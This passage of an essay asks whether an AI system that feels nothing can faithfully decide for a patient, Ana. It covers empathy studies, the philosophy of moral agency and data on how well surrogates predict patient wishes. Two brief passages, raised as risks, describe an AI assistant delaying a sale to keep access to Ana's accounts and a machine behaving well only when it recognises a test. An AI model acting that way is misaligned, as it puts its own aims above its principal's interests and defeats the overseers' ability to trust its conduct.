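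The evidence that experience helps people judge others' reactions is better when both people have the experience at about the same time. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) describes an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which participants guessed how someone had reacted to a series of emotionally powerful pictures. Participants who saw the pictures themselves were much more accurate than those who watched the person's face. They may have used their own reactions as a guide, which an unfeeling system could not do. Or they may have been more accurate because they knew what the person was reacting to. Researchers could test these explanations by giving some participants only a written description of each picture, or by testing a language model on the same descriptions.

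Having an experience many times can also make people's own reactions a worse guide to how others will react. *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care* (Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren, 2015) reports a finding by Campbell and colleagues that people who had heard a joke many times became worse at predicting how funny others would find it. They no longer found it very funny themselves, and didn't allow for this. Similarly, a nurse who had grown used to intensive care alarms could underestimate how much they would frighten Ana.

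### When experience reduces concern

The mothers in Hodges's study received more sympathy from women who had been through the same thing. Ruttan and colleagues asked whether this still happens when the other person isn't coping. In one experiment, people taking part in a polar plunge, a jump into icy water, read about a man who lost his nerve and went home. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who had already jumped rated their compassion for him at 3.5 on average, while those still waiting rated theirs at 4.6.

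The people who had jumped may simply have learned that it was easier than it looked. To test this, Ruttan and colleagues had students take an exhausting 20-minute memory test and judge an employee who had been too tired to finish it. Students who were in the middle of the test judged him more kindly than those who had taken it a week earlier, although both groups knew what it was like. The researchers suggest that people remember getting through a hardship but cannot bring back how it felt. In a study of unemployment, people who had found work again thought unemployment was easier to overcome than the other participants did, and this partly explained their lower compassion for a jobless man who had started selling drugs.

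The loss of compassion depended on the other person failing to cope. In another study, former victims of bullying felt less compassion than others did for a bullied student who lashed out violently (4.9 against 5.4). They felt slightly more for a bullied student who was coping (6.0 against 5.7), though that difference could easily be due to chance. Most people do not expect former victims to have less compassion for the violent student. When the researchers asked 112 people which of two teachers would punish that student more leniently, 99 chose the one who had overcome bullying as a teenager.

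These results suggest caution in choosing a stand-in because she "knows what it's like". A nurse who endured a ventilator and recovered may think less of Ana for wanting to refuse one. However, the experiments measured compassion for characters in short stories and willingness to help them. They did not measure accuracy or whether anyone felt understood. A system without feelings would not be misled by a fading memory of hardship, but it might feel no compassion to begin with. It could also learn the same harshness from text by people who say they managed perfectly well.

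### Imagining another's view and asking about it

Most people judge an experience they have not had by imagining themselves in the place of someone who has. A system that felt nothing could not do this in the ordinary way. How much it would lose depends on how well imagining works.

Eyal and colleagues ran 25 experiments on whether taking another person's perspective helps people judge that person accurately. Participants judged, for example, whether a smile was genuine or which activities their partner would enjoy, and some were first told to imagine themselves in the other person's position. Across all the experiments, this instruction made people slightly less accurate, although about two-thirds of the 336 people who read about some of the tests predicted that it would help. Those given the instruction relied less on their own views, but what they relied on instead was no better.

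In the last experiment, one member of each of 104 couples predicted how much the other would agree with 20 statements, on a seven-point scale. The couples had been together for ten years on average. People who used any strategy they liked averaged 4.9 exactly correct predictions. Those who first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life, as if they were the partner, averaged 4.0. Those who spent the five minutes asking their partner about the statements averaged 8.6. Asking helped only with the statements they had discussed. The researchers had chosen statements that were unrelated to one another.

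Unsurprisingly, people did better after hearing the answers, but they didn't realise how much better. All the groups were about equally confident, and all greatly overestimated how many answers they had got right. So when Ana's sister says she is sure what Ana would want, we can't tell from her confidence whether she once asked Ana or only imagined what Ana would say.

The experiments show that more deliberate effort to imagine another person's mind doesn't make predictions about that person more accurate. They don't show that people could manage without imagining one another's minds at all. As Eyal and colleagues point out, the participants who received no instruction were also predicting what someone thought, and may have used simulation without being told to. The researchers also note that taking someone's perspective has benefits other than accuracy, including greater empathy and a stronger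 sense of connection. A system that asked Ana good questions might therefore predict her answers better than a relative who relied on imagination, without feeling any closer to her.

Asking others also works for experiences one has never had. Eyal and colleagues cite an experiment by Gilbert and colleagues in which people predicted how they would feel about an event. They predicted better when they learned how someone else had felt about it than when they learned details of the event, though they tended to expect the opposite. This supports the idea that Ana could rationally rely on former patients' reports. The participants presumably used their own knowledge of feelings to interpret the reports, so the experiment doesn't show how a stand-in without feelings would have done.

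### Why patients and outsiders disagree

People with an illness or disability generally rate their lives more highly than healthy people expect to rate theirs in the same condition. If this is also true of people on ventilators, Ana may expect life on one to be worse than patients say it is. Whether she would be mistaken depends on why the ratings differ.

*In the Literature* (2005), a review in the American Medical Association's ethics journal, compares two explanations for why patients and healthy people judge the same condition differently. Paul Menzel emphasises *adaptation*, in which people adjust to a change in their health. A pianist who loses the use of her hands might take up teaching and come to value it as much. Peter Ubel emphasises a *focusing illusion* among healthy people. When they imagine being paralysed, they think about not walking and forget that they would still enjoy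 gossip, music and dinner. Both explanations can be true, since patients may adapt to their condition while healthy people overlook the parts of life it leaves unchanged.

Outsiders may also focus too much on the beginning of an experience. *The impact of considering adaptation in health state valuation* (Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel, 2005) describes the hypothesis that healthy people picture the first difficult period of a condition without considering that patients can get used to it. A sighted person who walks around a room in a blindfold to learn about blindness faces a similar problem, because the exercise resembles the first few minutes of being blind rather than a life of it. Even a real experience can therefore mislead someone if it reflects an unrepresentative part of living with the condition.

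Another possibility is that patients use the rating scale differently. A woman on a ventilator who rates her life 70 out of 100 may mean 70 compared with other people on ventilators, while a healthy person compares the same life with their own. Their ratings would then differ even if they agreed about what the life was like. To test this, researchers asked people with and without lung disease or diabetes to rank the disease among other misfortunes as well as rate it. Patients also ranked their own disease as less bad than people without it did. Using the scale differently cannot explain this, because the ranking did not use the scale.

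Adaptation also has limits. In some studies that followed people over time, life satisfaction did not recover after they became disabled. Patients' ratings also come only from those alive and well enough to answer, which matters a great deal for a condition as serious as long-term dependence on a ventilator.

These studies measure accuracy only roughly, by comparing groups' ratings. They do not measure how much outsiders care about patients, or whether patients feel understood by them. An outsider can pity a patient deeply and still be wrong about her life. The outsiders had plenty of experience of pain, fear and boredom and still made poor predictions, so having had some experiences does not guarantee that a stand-in will judge a particular one well. The studies show that patients' reports contain information that healthy people often fail to imagine, but not that a stand-in with no experiences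 would do better.

The explanations also have different consequences for Ana. If she is overlooking the parts of her life that would stay the same, telling her about them corrects an error, and she would presumably want to know. If patients are content because they have come to care about different things, she could accept their ratings and still not want to become someone who cares about those things. Her stand-in can show her the ratings while she is well and ask whether they change her mind.

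## Whether an agent that feels nothing can understand and hold values

Suppose Ana's system has read thousands of patients' accounts and can predict, as well as anyone could, how much she would suffer on a ventilator. It might still fail to understand why her suffering matters, because nothing matters to it. Philosophers usually approach this problem by asking whether a machine could be a *moral agent*, something that can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. Ana's system may not need to be a moral agent, but the debate includes detailed arguments about whether understanding and valuing require feeling.

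### From feeling to moral reasons

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that algorithms are not moral agents, and that even a zombie that behaved exactly as decent people do would not be one. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To understand what it means to inflict pain, one must know from experience what pain is like.
2. A being that cannot feel cannot value anything.
3. A being that values nothing cannot act for moral reasons.
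4. Moral agents act for moral reasons, so a being that cannot feel is not a moral agent.

Véliz thinks an agent needs only some sense of what pleasure and pain are like, though closer experience helps. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour because she has felt other pains. To show what an agent without this sense lacks, Véliz imagines a zombie standing on someone's foot. The person says that it hurts, and the zombie steps off. Véliz doubts that the zombie has responded to the reason the person gave, since it has never felt pain.

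The claim about valuing comes from Hume, who held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally. When people consider doing something, they imagine its effects, and they flinch at the thought of injuring someone or smile at the thought of making a friend happy. A machine that felt nothing could have a list of "values", each with a numerical weight, but Véliz denies that any of them would really be values. In her view, if the machine offered to carry a stranger's shopping, it would be following an instruction rather than acting because the stranger's arms ached.

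Feeling teaches an agent what harm is and motivates it to avoid causing harm. Véliz addresses motivation by quoting David Shoemaker, who says that without feeling all options would be "on an equal footing". This is false if it means that an agent without feeling couldn't choose between options. A chess program can choose one move over another, and Ana's system can rank her invitations. If Shoemaker means only that no option would *feel* more important than another, he is right, but we still need an argument that ranking things without feeling isn't valuing them.

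Some of the supporting evidence is out of date. Véliz wrote that people can only programme an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons. But a language model today may well change its advice about a sale if someone tells it that the buyer teaches piano to poor children. Véliz could reply that the model has processed the sentence but still doesn't care about the children. Her case would then depend only on the model's lack of feeling, and no longer on the inability of older software to respond to reasons.

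### Four capacities without feeling

Semler argues that four capacities that moral agency seems to require could each exist without consciousness. One is intentional action, which requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Kaitlyn packs her passport for Zurich because she believes that Switzerland is a country, but believing this doesn't feel like anything. Thea wants a marker so that she can write on the whiteboard, but she needn't crave it. A critic could say that Thea wants the marker only because she wants something further, such as to share what she knows, and that her reasons must eventually lead to something she feels strongly about. Semler doubts this, because the desire to share knowledge may have no particular feel either. But Kaitlyn and Thea are both conscious, so the examples leave open whether a being with no experiences could have beliefs and desires.

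A moral agent also needs moral concepts and other concepts that moral reasoning uses, such as pain. Semler points out that people have a third-person concept of pain as well as a first-person one. Ana uses the first-person concept when her own hip hurts and the third-person one when she thinks about her sister's back pain. An agent could have everything in the concept except the knowledge of how pain feels. It would know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. Semler thinks this is enough for the agent to know its obligations, and adds that nobody possesses any concept completely.

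An agent that feels nothing might say that pain is bad only because people say so, without understanding why it is bad. Kahane (2010) defends a "normative knowledge argument" along these lines in *Feeling pain for the very first time*, on which someone who first feels pain learns why it is bad as well as what it is like. Semler offers an apparent counterexample. Nobody can fathom what suffering is like for an octopus, yet people understand why it is wrong to make one suffer. They may, however, be reasoning from their own pain, even if it is very different from an octopus's.

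In Semler's account, an agent responds to moral reasons by noticing what is morally relevant, counting it for or against an act, and changing course because of it. In her example, Aleks can take a quick way home that would injure a bystander or a slower way that would injure nobody. He has to notice the bystander, count the injury against the quick route, and take the slower one. Someone could tell him about the bystander, and he could weigh the injury without emotion. Véliz thinks that an agent must feel the pull of a reason to respond to it. But people sometimes follow their reasoning even when their feelings pull the other way. Semler says that if we learned someone had made a series of sensible moral decisions without any feeling influencing her, we would not conclude that she was unable to respond to reasons.

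An agent could do all this from a rulebook and understand none of it. For understanding, Semler uses an account by Hills, on which someone who understands why a claim is true has six abilities. Suppose the claim is that it would be wrong for a stand-in to read Ana's letters to her late husband, and the explanation is that she wrote them for him alone. Someone who understands this can:

1. follow the explanation when another person gives it
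2. give the explanation in her own words
3. conclude that reading the letters is wrong, or probably wrong, from the fact that Ana wrote them for him alone
4. draw the right conclusion about a similar case, such as a diary Ana kept only for herself
5. supply the explanation, given that reading the letters is wrong
6. supply the right explanation for the diary, given that reading it is wrong

These are all abilities to reason, and Semler sees nothing in them that requires feeling. Another philosopher, Sliwa, objects that people can know an act is wrong without being able to explain why, and thinks emotional experience gives a fuller picture of what makes an act wrong. But Sliwa allows that people can reach moral understanding in other ways.

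A system can have all six abilities and still fail a principal in two ways. It can give the right explanation but act on some other consideration, or it can give a reason the wrong weight. For example, it might explain well why it is bad to leave Ana gasping for breath, yet rate this as about as bad as leaving her with a stiff neck.

### Moral emotions, psychopathy and autism

Raffaele Rodogno, who wrote on robots and the limits of morality in the collection *Social Robots*, thinks an agent that feels nothing would already have trouble with the concept of wrongness. As Semler reports his view, nobody can use *morally wrong* correctly without a firm grasp of when certain emotions are appropriate. Rodogno compares such an agent to a blind person with a device that identifies the light frequency of whatever she touches. She can draw most of the conclusions about colour that sighted people draw,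 but she cannot grasp why a colour makes people calm or cheerful, because that effect depends on how the colour looks.

Semler replies that it is too strict to deny this woman the concept of red because she can't make a few inferences. Semler's second reply is that the woman may be able to make them after all, since she can learn that blue calms people, and could guess that red suggests anger because blood and fire are red. The third is that nobody has shown that a system without emotions would misuse the concept of wrongness. Research on people born blind supports the second reply, since they work out a good deal about appearance by inference. But they also make some characteristic errors, so an agent that worked out right and wrong by inference might make odd mistakes too.

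Philosophers have also looked for evidence in people with unusual emotional lives. Kennett argues that autistic people lack empathy but deliberate well about morality, so empathy isn't necessary for moral agency. Aaltola distinguishes *cognitive empathy*, representing what someone else feels, from *affective empathy*, feeling some of it oneself. She describes psychopaths as having high cognitive and low affective empathy, and autistic people as the reverse, and concludes that moral agency requires affective empathy. The two arguments depend on incompatible descriptions of autism, because Kennett's works only if autistic people lack whatever kind of empathy might be necessary, while Aaltola's works only if they have it. Neither description is likely to fit everyone with the diagnosis.

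Véliz says that psychopaths can report what other people consider wrong but have no moral convictions themselves. She adds that the psychopaths who tolerate the most pain tend to be the most callous, so a dulled sense of pain may contribute to indifference. Semler replies that psychopaths may understand morality and choose to ignore it, which would make them moral agents, though bad ones. If they aren't moral agents, their poor rational self-control could be the reason. The evidence can't settle this, because psychopaths do have feelings and differ from other people in many ways at once. But if Aaltola describes them correctly, someone can know accurately what another person feels and still treat her badly, so Ana would be unwise to infer loyalty from good predictions.

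People born without the ability to feel physical pain provide a closer test of whether understanding pain requires having felt it. *Walking a fine line* describes a brain-imaging study by Danziger and colleagues in which seeing others in pain activated two of the same brain regions in these people as in everyone else. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* notes that they also used additional frontal regions, and may have been inferring what others sense more directly. That paper's own experiment supports Véliz's view, since it links a person's sensitivity to pain with their brain's response to someone else's. But brain responses don't show how accurately anyone judges another person's suffering. *Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity* reports that people with one genetic form of the condition have a full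 range of emotions, including painful ones, so Véliz could say that they have all the experience she asks for.

### What the zombie can show

Semler says a zombie would use concepts as humans do, because it functions exactly as a human does even though it feels nothing. If it harms someone, it can explain why this was wrong and offer to compensate the victim, and she can't see why its lack of feeling should stop us from holding it responsible. Véliz considers a very similar creature and thinks the idea that it is a moral agent is incoherent.

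The zombie thought experiment can't show which view is right, because each view already determines whether the zombie understands. The experiment stipulates that the zombie loses its feelings but still does everything it did before. If such a creature is possible, the behaviour doesn't require feeling. Whether the behaviour amounts to understanding depends on what understanding is. The zombie has it by definition if understanding consists of abilities like the six on Hills's list, but lacks it by definition if understanding includes knowing what pain is like.

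Some philosophers deny that an agent that feels nothing could understand or hold values. Smithies, for example, holds that a zombie couldn't even think. He argues that a rational belief is one that would survive ideal critical reflection, and that such reflection requires introspection, which requires consciousness. In *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies*, Shepherd answers that a zombie could have a capacity that works just as introspection does. He also points to evidence that people's unconscious beliefs and intentions take part in rational inference. The second answer is better because it is about real minds, though Smithies could say that those beliefs count as thoughts only because of their links to conscious ones.

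The zombie also doesn't help much in judging a real system, because its good conduct is stipulated. It is defined as a copy of a person whose feelings may have shaped that conduct over a lifetime. Ana's system has to learn good conduct through training, and no thought experiment can establish how well a system can learn it without feeling. Semler accepts that nothing that exists today has moral understanding without consciousness, and that her claim is speculative to that extent. But she thinks she has at least shifted the burden of proof to those who say some minimum of feeling is necessary.

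Semler is probably right that anyone who claims a little experience of pain is enough to understand everyone else's suffering has to explain how. In her example, Mel has felt sad but never depressed, and a depressed friend could fairly resent the suggestion that Mel understands depression from having felt sad. Whatever Mel does understand about depression must come largely from other sources. Véliz can still reply that ordinary sadness is necessary for this understanding, though not sufficient. Nobody has found a way to test that claim on humans, because all of them have felt some sadness.

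### When everything depends on how bad it is

To support her view of understanding, Semler quotes Dror, who says that people outside an oppressed group may not know exactly what a member's pain feels like, but what really matters is "that (and perhaps how much) someone was hurt". For many moral purposes, knowing that someone was or would be hurt is enough. Aleks doesn't need to know how much a broken wrist hurts to tell that he shouldn't injure the bystander.

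The ventilator decision depends on the part in brackets, the amounts. Everyone involved knows that breathlessness is bad and that dying is a loss. The doctors need to know whether months of breathlessness would be worse *for Ana* than dying, and an agent that had the whole concept of pain except the amounts couldn't tell them. So "most of the concept" is enough for Ana only if it includes the amounts.

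Even a system that feels nothing can use Ana's comparisons with her broken hip. And people who have felt pain can still misjudge how much pain someone else is in. *Individual Differences and Similarities in the Judgement of Facial Pain* cites a study by Davoudi and colleagues in which nurses, who had presumably all been in pain at some point, rated the pain of patients with heart disease. Their ratings were accurate 60% of the time, too low 27.6% and too high 12.4%.

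Feeling may matter more when there is no direct evidence of what a patient wants. If a patient can't speak and has left no comparisons, a nurse can still imagine the tube in her own throat and use her reaction as a rough estimate of the patient's. An unfeeling system can rely only on what it knows about other patients. Imagining the experience can also help the nurse notice mistakes. If an arithmetic error makes six months of suffocation look no worse than a weekend of boredom, a person who pictures those months will probably sense that something is wrong, whereas a system would need some other check. Semler allows for this when she says that agents without consciousness might have to be more sensitive in other ways to compensate.

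### Tracking a value without holding it

Véliz and Semler disagree about whether a machine could be a moral agent in its own right. Ana wants a stand-in that serves *her* values, which may require less than moral agency. A stand-in *tracks* a value if it acts as the value requires, in new situations as well as familiar ones, and adjusts when the principal's priorities change. It *holds* the value if it cares about the valued thing itself and would give that as its own reason for acting.

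Suppose Ana is a churchgoer and her carer is an atheist. The carer drives her to Mass every Sunday, looks up the times of services when they travel, and phones the priest when Ana is too ill to go out. She acts faithfully on a value she doesn't hold. A carer's own values can even make her less faithful. A carer who was devout in a different church might be tempted to steer Ana towards it, and a surrogate who believed that doctors must always prolong life might overrule her about the ventilator. The non-conscious moral agent that Semler describes could have the same problem, because if it responds to moral reasons for itself, it may sometimes conclude that Ana is wrong.

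The atheist does hold some value, such as respect for Ana or pride in doing her job properly. Perhaps a stand-in can track someone's values only if it cares about something itself, in which case an unfeeling system couldn't do it. Philosophers disagree about whether a being without feelings can care about anything. Chalmers's Vulcans, who feel no pleasure or pain, are still supposed to value their goals. DeGrazia, whom Shepherd quotes, doubts that "values" is the right word for aims a being doesn't care about emotionally. Mogensen, in *Once More Without Feeling*, points to plausible views on which autonomy itself requires consciousness.

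Whether an unfeeling system can hold values depends largely on what "care" means. If caring about something means having feelings about it, such a system holds no values, by definition. If it means giving the thing weight for its own sake, the system might hold some. The answer could affect whether we owe the system any consideration or can blame it. It matters much less to the sale of the piano, since a system that reliably sells to people who will play it does what Ana wants under either definition.

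Tracking a value reliably is difficult. Véliz describes a programmer who wants a machine not to make people suffer and tells it not to make them cry. The machine then won't vaccinate children, because vaccination makes them cry. The programmer adds an exception for vaccination, but the machine is still pursuing a stand-in for the value and will go wrong in the next case that nobody foresaw. This is a serious objection to relying on tracking, and it also applies to the imitator that learned to accept invitations because of its own warm replies. But the fault lies in what the machine has learned to aim at. Semler responds similarly to the claim that nobody can write morality down as rules, arguing that this is a problem with how people program machines, not with consciousness. People also mistake a sign for the thing it indicates. A visitor who loves Ana may try so hard to keep her smiling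 that Ana never gets to talk about dying.

### Loyalty under pressure

Following someone's values is easy when there is no pressure or incentive to do otherwise. But a dealer might offer Ana's stand-in a private commission, or a nephew might write that she has always meant him to have the piano and that there is no need to bother her about it. The legal duty of loyalty governs how an agent should behave in such cases, but Ana may want to know what would make a machine behave that way.

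Caring is much of what leads people to act on their values. Ana's sister, for example, would turn down the commission even if nobody could ever find out, and she would look into things without being told to. Semler agrees that feeling is a strong motive for humans. But most philosophers reject the view that people act only for their own pleasure, and she argues that another kind of motive could take the place of feeling. An agent without consciousness could still desire that others do well. It might even have fewer selfish desires, since it gets no enjoyment from satisfying them.

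A system without selfish feelings can still have aims that compete with Ana's. Véliz discusses Omohundro's argument that AI systems will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, because these things help with almost any goal. She objects to calling such tendencies "drives", since the system feels no urge. But if Ana's assistant delayed the sale to keep its access to her accounts, its lack of cravings would not help her.

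Ana needs an agent with a *stable disposition* to serve her values, even when disloyalty would be rewarded and nobody is watching. A rule to check with her before any sale to a relative is too narrow, because it protects her from the nephew but not from whoever tries next. Caring protects her better than such a rule because someone who cares about Ana has a reason to look into anything that might harm her. If a system were as sensitive as her sister to any kind of harm to Ana, and as hard to bribe or fool, Ana's interests would be just as safe with it, and perhaps safer if the sister is fond of the nephew.

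It is hard to tell whether a system has such a disposition. People know from their own lives roughly how affection works, so if Ana's sister sits up with her through three bad nights, Ana has some evidence of how her sister will behave when the nephew writes. That evidence is fallible, since some people steal from relatives they love. A machine's declaration of devotion is much weaker evidence, because the machine may have learned the words from people who meant them. The only good evidence is how the machine behaves when it has something to gain from betraying her, but a machine that can recognise a test may behave well only in tests.

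For some decisions, Ana may value the decision-maker's caring for its own sake. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, Semler (2025) supposes that developers have built machines that are real moral agents but have no experiences, and argues that we may still sometimes prefer a conscious decision-maker. Such machines would have no feelings, and nobody could wrong them. She thinks these differences matter when a decision involves a relationship or certain forms of responsibility. Ana might want someone who will grieve for her to make the decision to let her die. This is also one of her values, and a machine can act on it without feeling grief, by telling the doctors to ask her sister.

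### A trustee that feels nothing

A *corporate trustee* is a company, often a bank, that holds and manages property for someone else's benefit. Suppose Ana leaves money in trust with a bank to pay for piano lessons for children whose parents can't afford them. The bank itself has never enjoyed music. The officers who run the trust change every few years, and some of them find piano music tedious. The bank can still choose good teachers, drop one who stops turning up, and keep the lessons going for fifty years. An institution can evidently serve a value that neither it nor anyone in it holds.

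Corporations have conscious members, as Semler notes, so it doesn't follow that feeling is dispensable. The bank's loyalty draws on its officers' feelings, though not necessarily on feelings about Ana or her piano. Suppose the bank's sales department wants the trust's money in the bank's own expensive funds, and the officer in charge refuses. She may love music or feel for the children, or she may be afraid of losing her job or just hate breaking rules. Any of these feelings would lead her to protect the money, but only the first two have anything to do with what Ana cared about.

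The bank could replace its officers one at a time with software that refuses the same requests and reports the same conflicts of interest. As long as every decision stays the same, the children get the same lessons, and it is hard to say at which replacement the trust stopped being carried out faithfully. Like the zombie example, this one assumes good conduct, which a real system would have to demonstrate.

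The decisions would be most likely to change in cases that neither Ana's instructions nor the bank's procedures cover. An officer visits a lesson and finds that the teacher plays beautifully, keeps perfect records and frightens the children. No form has a question about that. She notices because she was once a frightened child, or because the room makes her uncomfortable. Software might notice too if someone had set it up to ask the children, or if it had learned what to look for from other people's memories of music lessons.

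A court can also hold the officers to account. Véliz argues that locking up a machine that values nothing would be only for show, and that blaming it lets the people who built and deployed it escape blame. If the software lost Ana's money, a judge could still order the bank to repay it, and the directors would have to explain why they had left nobody in charge.

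## Deciding for patients who can no longer be asked

If Ana fell into a coma, her doctors might need a decision about the ventilator within days. Hospitals often face this problem. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* cites studies in which a quarter to a third of adults in hospital could not decide for themselves when an important decision came up. Medicine therefore has established rules for choosing on a patient's behalf, and researchers have measured how well relatives apply the main one. The results have led some ethicists to propose that software should help.

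### The order of the standards

Doctors first look for an *advance directive*, a document in which the patient, while she could still decide, said which treatments she would accept or who should choose for her. If she left none, or it doesn't cover the situation, her surrogate uses *substituted judgement*, which means trying to decide as she would have. If nobody knows enough about her for that, or she was never able to make such decisions, the surrogate acts in her *best interests*, which roughly means choosing what a reasonable person would think most beneficial for someone in her position.

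A directive comes first partly because it is better evidence than anyone's guess, and partly because it is also an act. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* quotes the philosophers Buchanan and Brock, who call directives "performative, not merely evidentiary". Ana refuses treatment by signing a directive, much as she sells her piano by signing a contract. But according to Broström's *The Substituted Judgment Standard* (2007), some ethicists put substituted judgement above the directive. They treat the document as very good evidence that can go out of date. If Ana signed a refusal at fifty but her recent letters suggest that she would now accept a few weeks on a ventilator, they would follow the letters.

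Broström traces substituted judgement to nineteenth-century law on people whom courts considered insane. Relatives of a rich man who had lost his reason would ask the court for some of the income he didn't need. No existing rule allowed a court to give it away, so judges reasoned that he would have given it himself if he were sane. Some judges wanted evidence about the particular man, while others asked only what a reasonable person would have done. Courts later extended the idea to organ donation, sterilisation and medical treatment.

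### What "would have decided" leaves open

Broström, Johansson and Nielsen (2007), in *What the patient would have decided*, argue that the standard gives surrogates little guidance because it leaves too much of the imagined situation open. The surrogate has to imagine the patient as competent, but the standard doesn't specify how competent she is, what mood she is in, or what she knows. According to Broström's thesis, the surrogate could, for example, picture the patient as she was when she last had capacity, as she was at her most capable, deciding in her usual way, or deciding under ideal conditions.

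What a patient would have decided can depend on when, and in what state, we imagine asking her. On the evening before her stroke, Ana was exhausted after a fall and would have refused all treatment, though at fifty she would have asked for every treatment available. After a good night's sleep and an hour with a lung specialist, she might have agreed to try the ventilator for two weeks. Her sister could truthfully describe any of these choices as what Ana would have decided.

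Earp and colleagues defend software that predicts patients' preferences. They think it should look for the treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, even if fear or weakness of will would have led her to choose something else. So a patient's terror of needles would not count against an intravenous drip. This is sensible for needles, but it lets whoever applies the standard dismiss an inconvenient refusal as mere fear or weakness. Ana's sister, for example, might see Ana's dread of hospitals as an irrational fear to set aside, or as part of what Ana cares about.

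### How well relatives predict

Nobody can check a surrogate's decision against the wishes of an unconscious patient. Researchers therefore describe hypothetical situations to people who can still answer, ask which treatments they would want, and separately ask their surrogates to predict the answers. In one scenario, the patient has spent months in a coma after a stroke, is on a ventilator, and is unlikely to wake. The researchers ask both people whether the patient would want doctors to try to revive her if her heart stopped.

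*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports a review of 16 such studies, which covered 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates predicted correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates the patient had chosen did no better than those the law would have assigned. Several studies found that doctors did worse than surrogates.

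Surrogates who had discussed treatment with the patient were no more accurate either. This is surprising, because questioning their partners helped people so much in the experiment with couples described earlier, though only with the statements they had discussed. If Ana says she wouldn't want to be "a vegetable", her sister still doesn't know whether Ana would want antibiotics for pneumonia after a moderate stroke, but the conversation may make her feel that she does. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which discussion made surrogates less likely to say they didn't know the patient's wishes, without clearly making them more accurate. It also cites studies in which some kinds of planning did help.

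Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that surrogates do worse in real cases, when they are grieving and have to absorb complicated medical facts. Broström objects that the studies don't measure substituted judgement. A patient answering a questionnaire in a clinic may know little about the treatment and may not have thought about it for long. If the standard is what she would decide with good information and time to reflect, a surrogate could get her questionnaire answer wrong and still make the right decision. This is a fair point about what the 68% means, but Broström has no evidence that surrogates predict considered decisions better than quick answers, and they could predict them worse.

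### What raw agreement hides

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* describes surrogates as only slightly better than chance at predicting patients' preferences. As with digital twins, a more useful baseline than chance is the accuracy of guessing the most common answer for every patient.

The study by Meier and colleagues allows a rough version of this calculation. They used a Swiss survey of 667 people aged 50 or over whose partners had also taken part. Respondents gave their own wishes for the end of life and said what they thought their partner wanted. Depending on the question, 35% to 81% of their answers about their partner were correct. More than 80% of respondents believed they knew their partner's wishes "rather" or "very" well. These confident respondents were more accurate on average, but about 42% of them were wrong about how much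 their partner cared about choosing where to die.

People were most accurate, at 81%, when predicting whether their partner would want to forgo life-prolonging treatment if incapacitated and unlikely to recover. But about 95% of participants would forgo it, so a stranger who always predicted "forgo" would have been more accurate. Across all three medical treatment questions, partners averaged 1.9 correct answers, while always giving the majority answer would have averaged about 2.2 (0.95 + 0.63 + 0.59). The comparison is a little unfair to the partners because they could say they had no idea, as about one in ten did on the life-prolonging question, and admitting ignorance is often better than guessing.

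The majority answer is also wrong for everyone in the minority. If Ana is one of the few who would want to be kept alive, her sister's knowledge of her could save her life. An overall accuracy score doesn't show how often relatives recognise such people.

It also doesn't show how relatives reach their correct answers. Hammami, Abuhdeeb and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, studied 90 pairs of relatives at a hospital in Saudi Arabia. Each person ranked 47 statements about the end of life by how much they mattered, then ranked them again as they thought their relative would. On average, the predicted rankings correlated at 0.42 with the relative's real ranking and at 0.68 with the predictor's own. When the researchers removed the part of the match that the predictor's own views could explain, the correlation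 with the relative's ranking fell from 0.42 to 0.26. They conclude that about 38% of the apparent accuracy, (0.42 − 0.26) / 0.42, came from shared background.

Spouses were the most confident in their ability to decide for each other, and siblings the least. Yet siblings' predictions resembled their relative's real views more often. By one measure, they did so in 55% of cases, compared with 38% for spouses and 32% for parents and children. The participants were 35 years old on average and mostly healthy, so older couples who have lived through illness together may do better.

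A surrogate can predict a patient's choice correctly just because the two think alike. Broström points out that deciding as one would for oneself seems wrong as a definition of a good surrogate decision but could be a fairly reliable rule of thumb. However, the rule doesn't help the surrogate notice when the patient would choose differently. If Ana's sister would accept almost any treatment to see another spring, she may assume that Ana would too.

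### Relatives against statistics

Shalowitz and colleagues tested a simple rule that uses no information about the individual patient. It predicts that people want life-saving treatment if it gives them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and that they don't want it otherwise. The rule came from surveys of Americans. In one, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery.

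The researchers applied the rule to scenarios from the earlier studies. It was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates were right in 78.4% of the same cases. Both figures are higher than 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier. The researchers had to leave out scenarios that the surveys didn't cover, and many of the rest involved familiar things such as comas and resuscitation. Many also gave no exact odds, so the researchers predicted "yes" when a scenario described the outlook positively and "no" when it described it negatively. The result is good evidence that a crude rule can match relatives on familiar questions, and weaker evidence that it can do so on unusual ones.

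In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a fuller version, a *patient preference predictor*. Researchers would survey many people about hypothetical treatments and measure how their answers vary with age, religion, education and other characteristics. Doctors could use the prediction for a patient to start a discussion, follow it unless the surrogate objected, or follow it unless there was a compelling reason to think it didn't fit the patient's values.

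*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports the first predictor of this kind to use machine learning. Its developers trained three models on data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. One used demographic facts, another used information that health records would probably contain, and the third used more detail about personal preferences. All three were better than a person's partner at predicting whether that person would want resuscitation, and the best was 70.6% accurate. Among the couples Meier and colleagues studied from the same survey programme, 63% of people wanted resuscitation. So the best model was probably only about seven percentage points more accurate than predicting "yes" for everyone.

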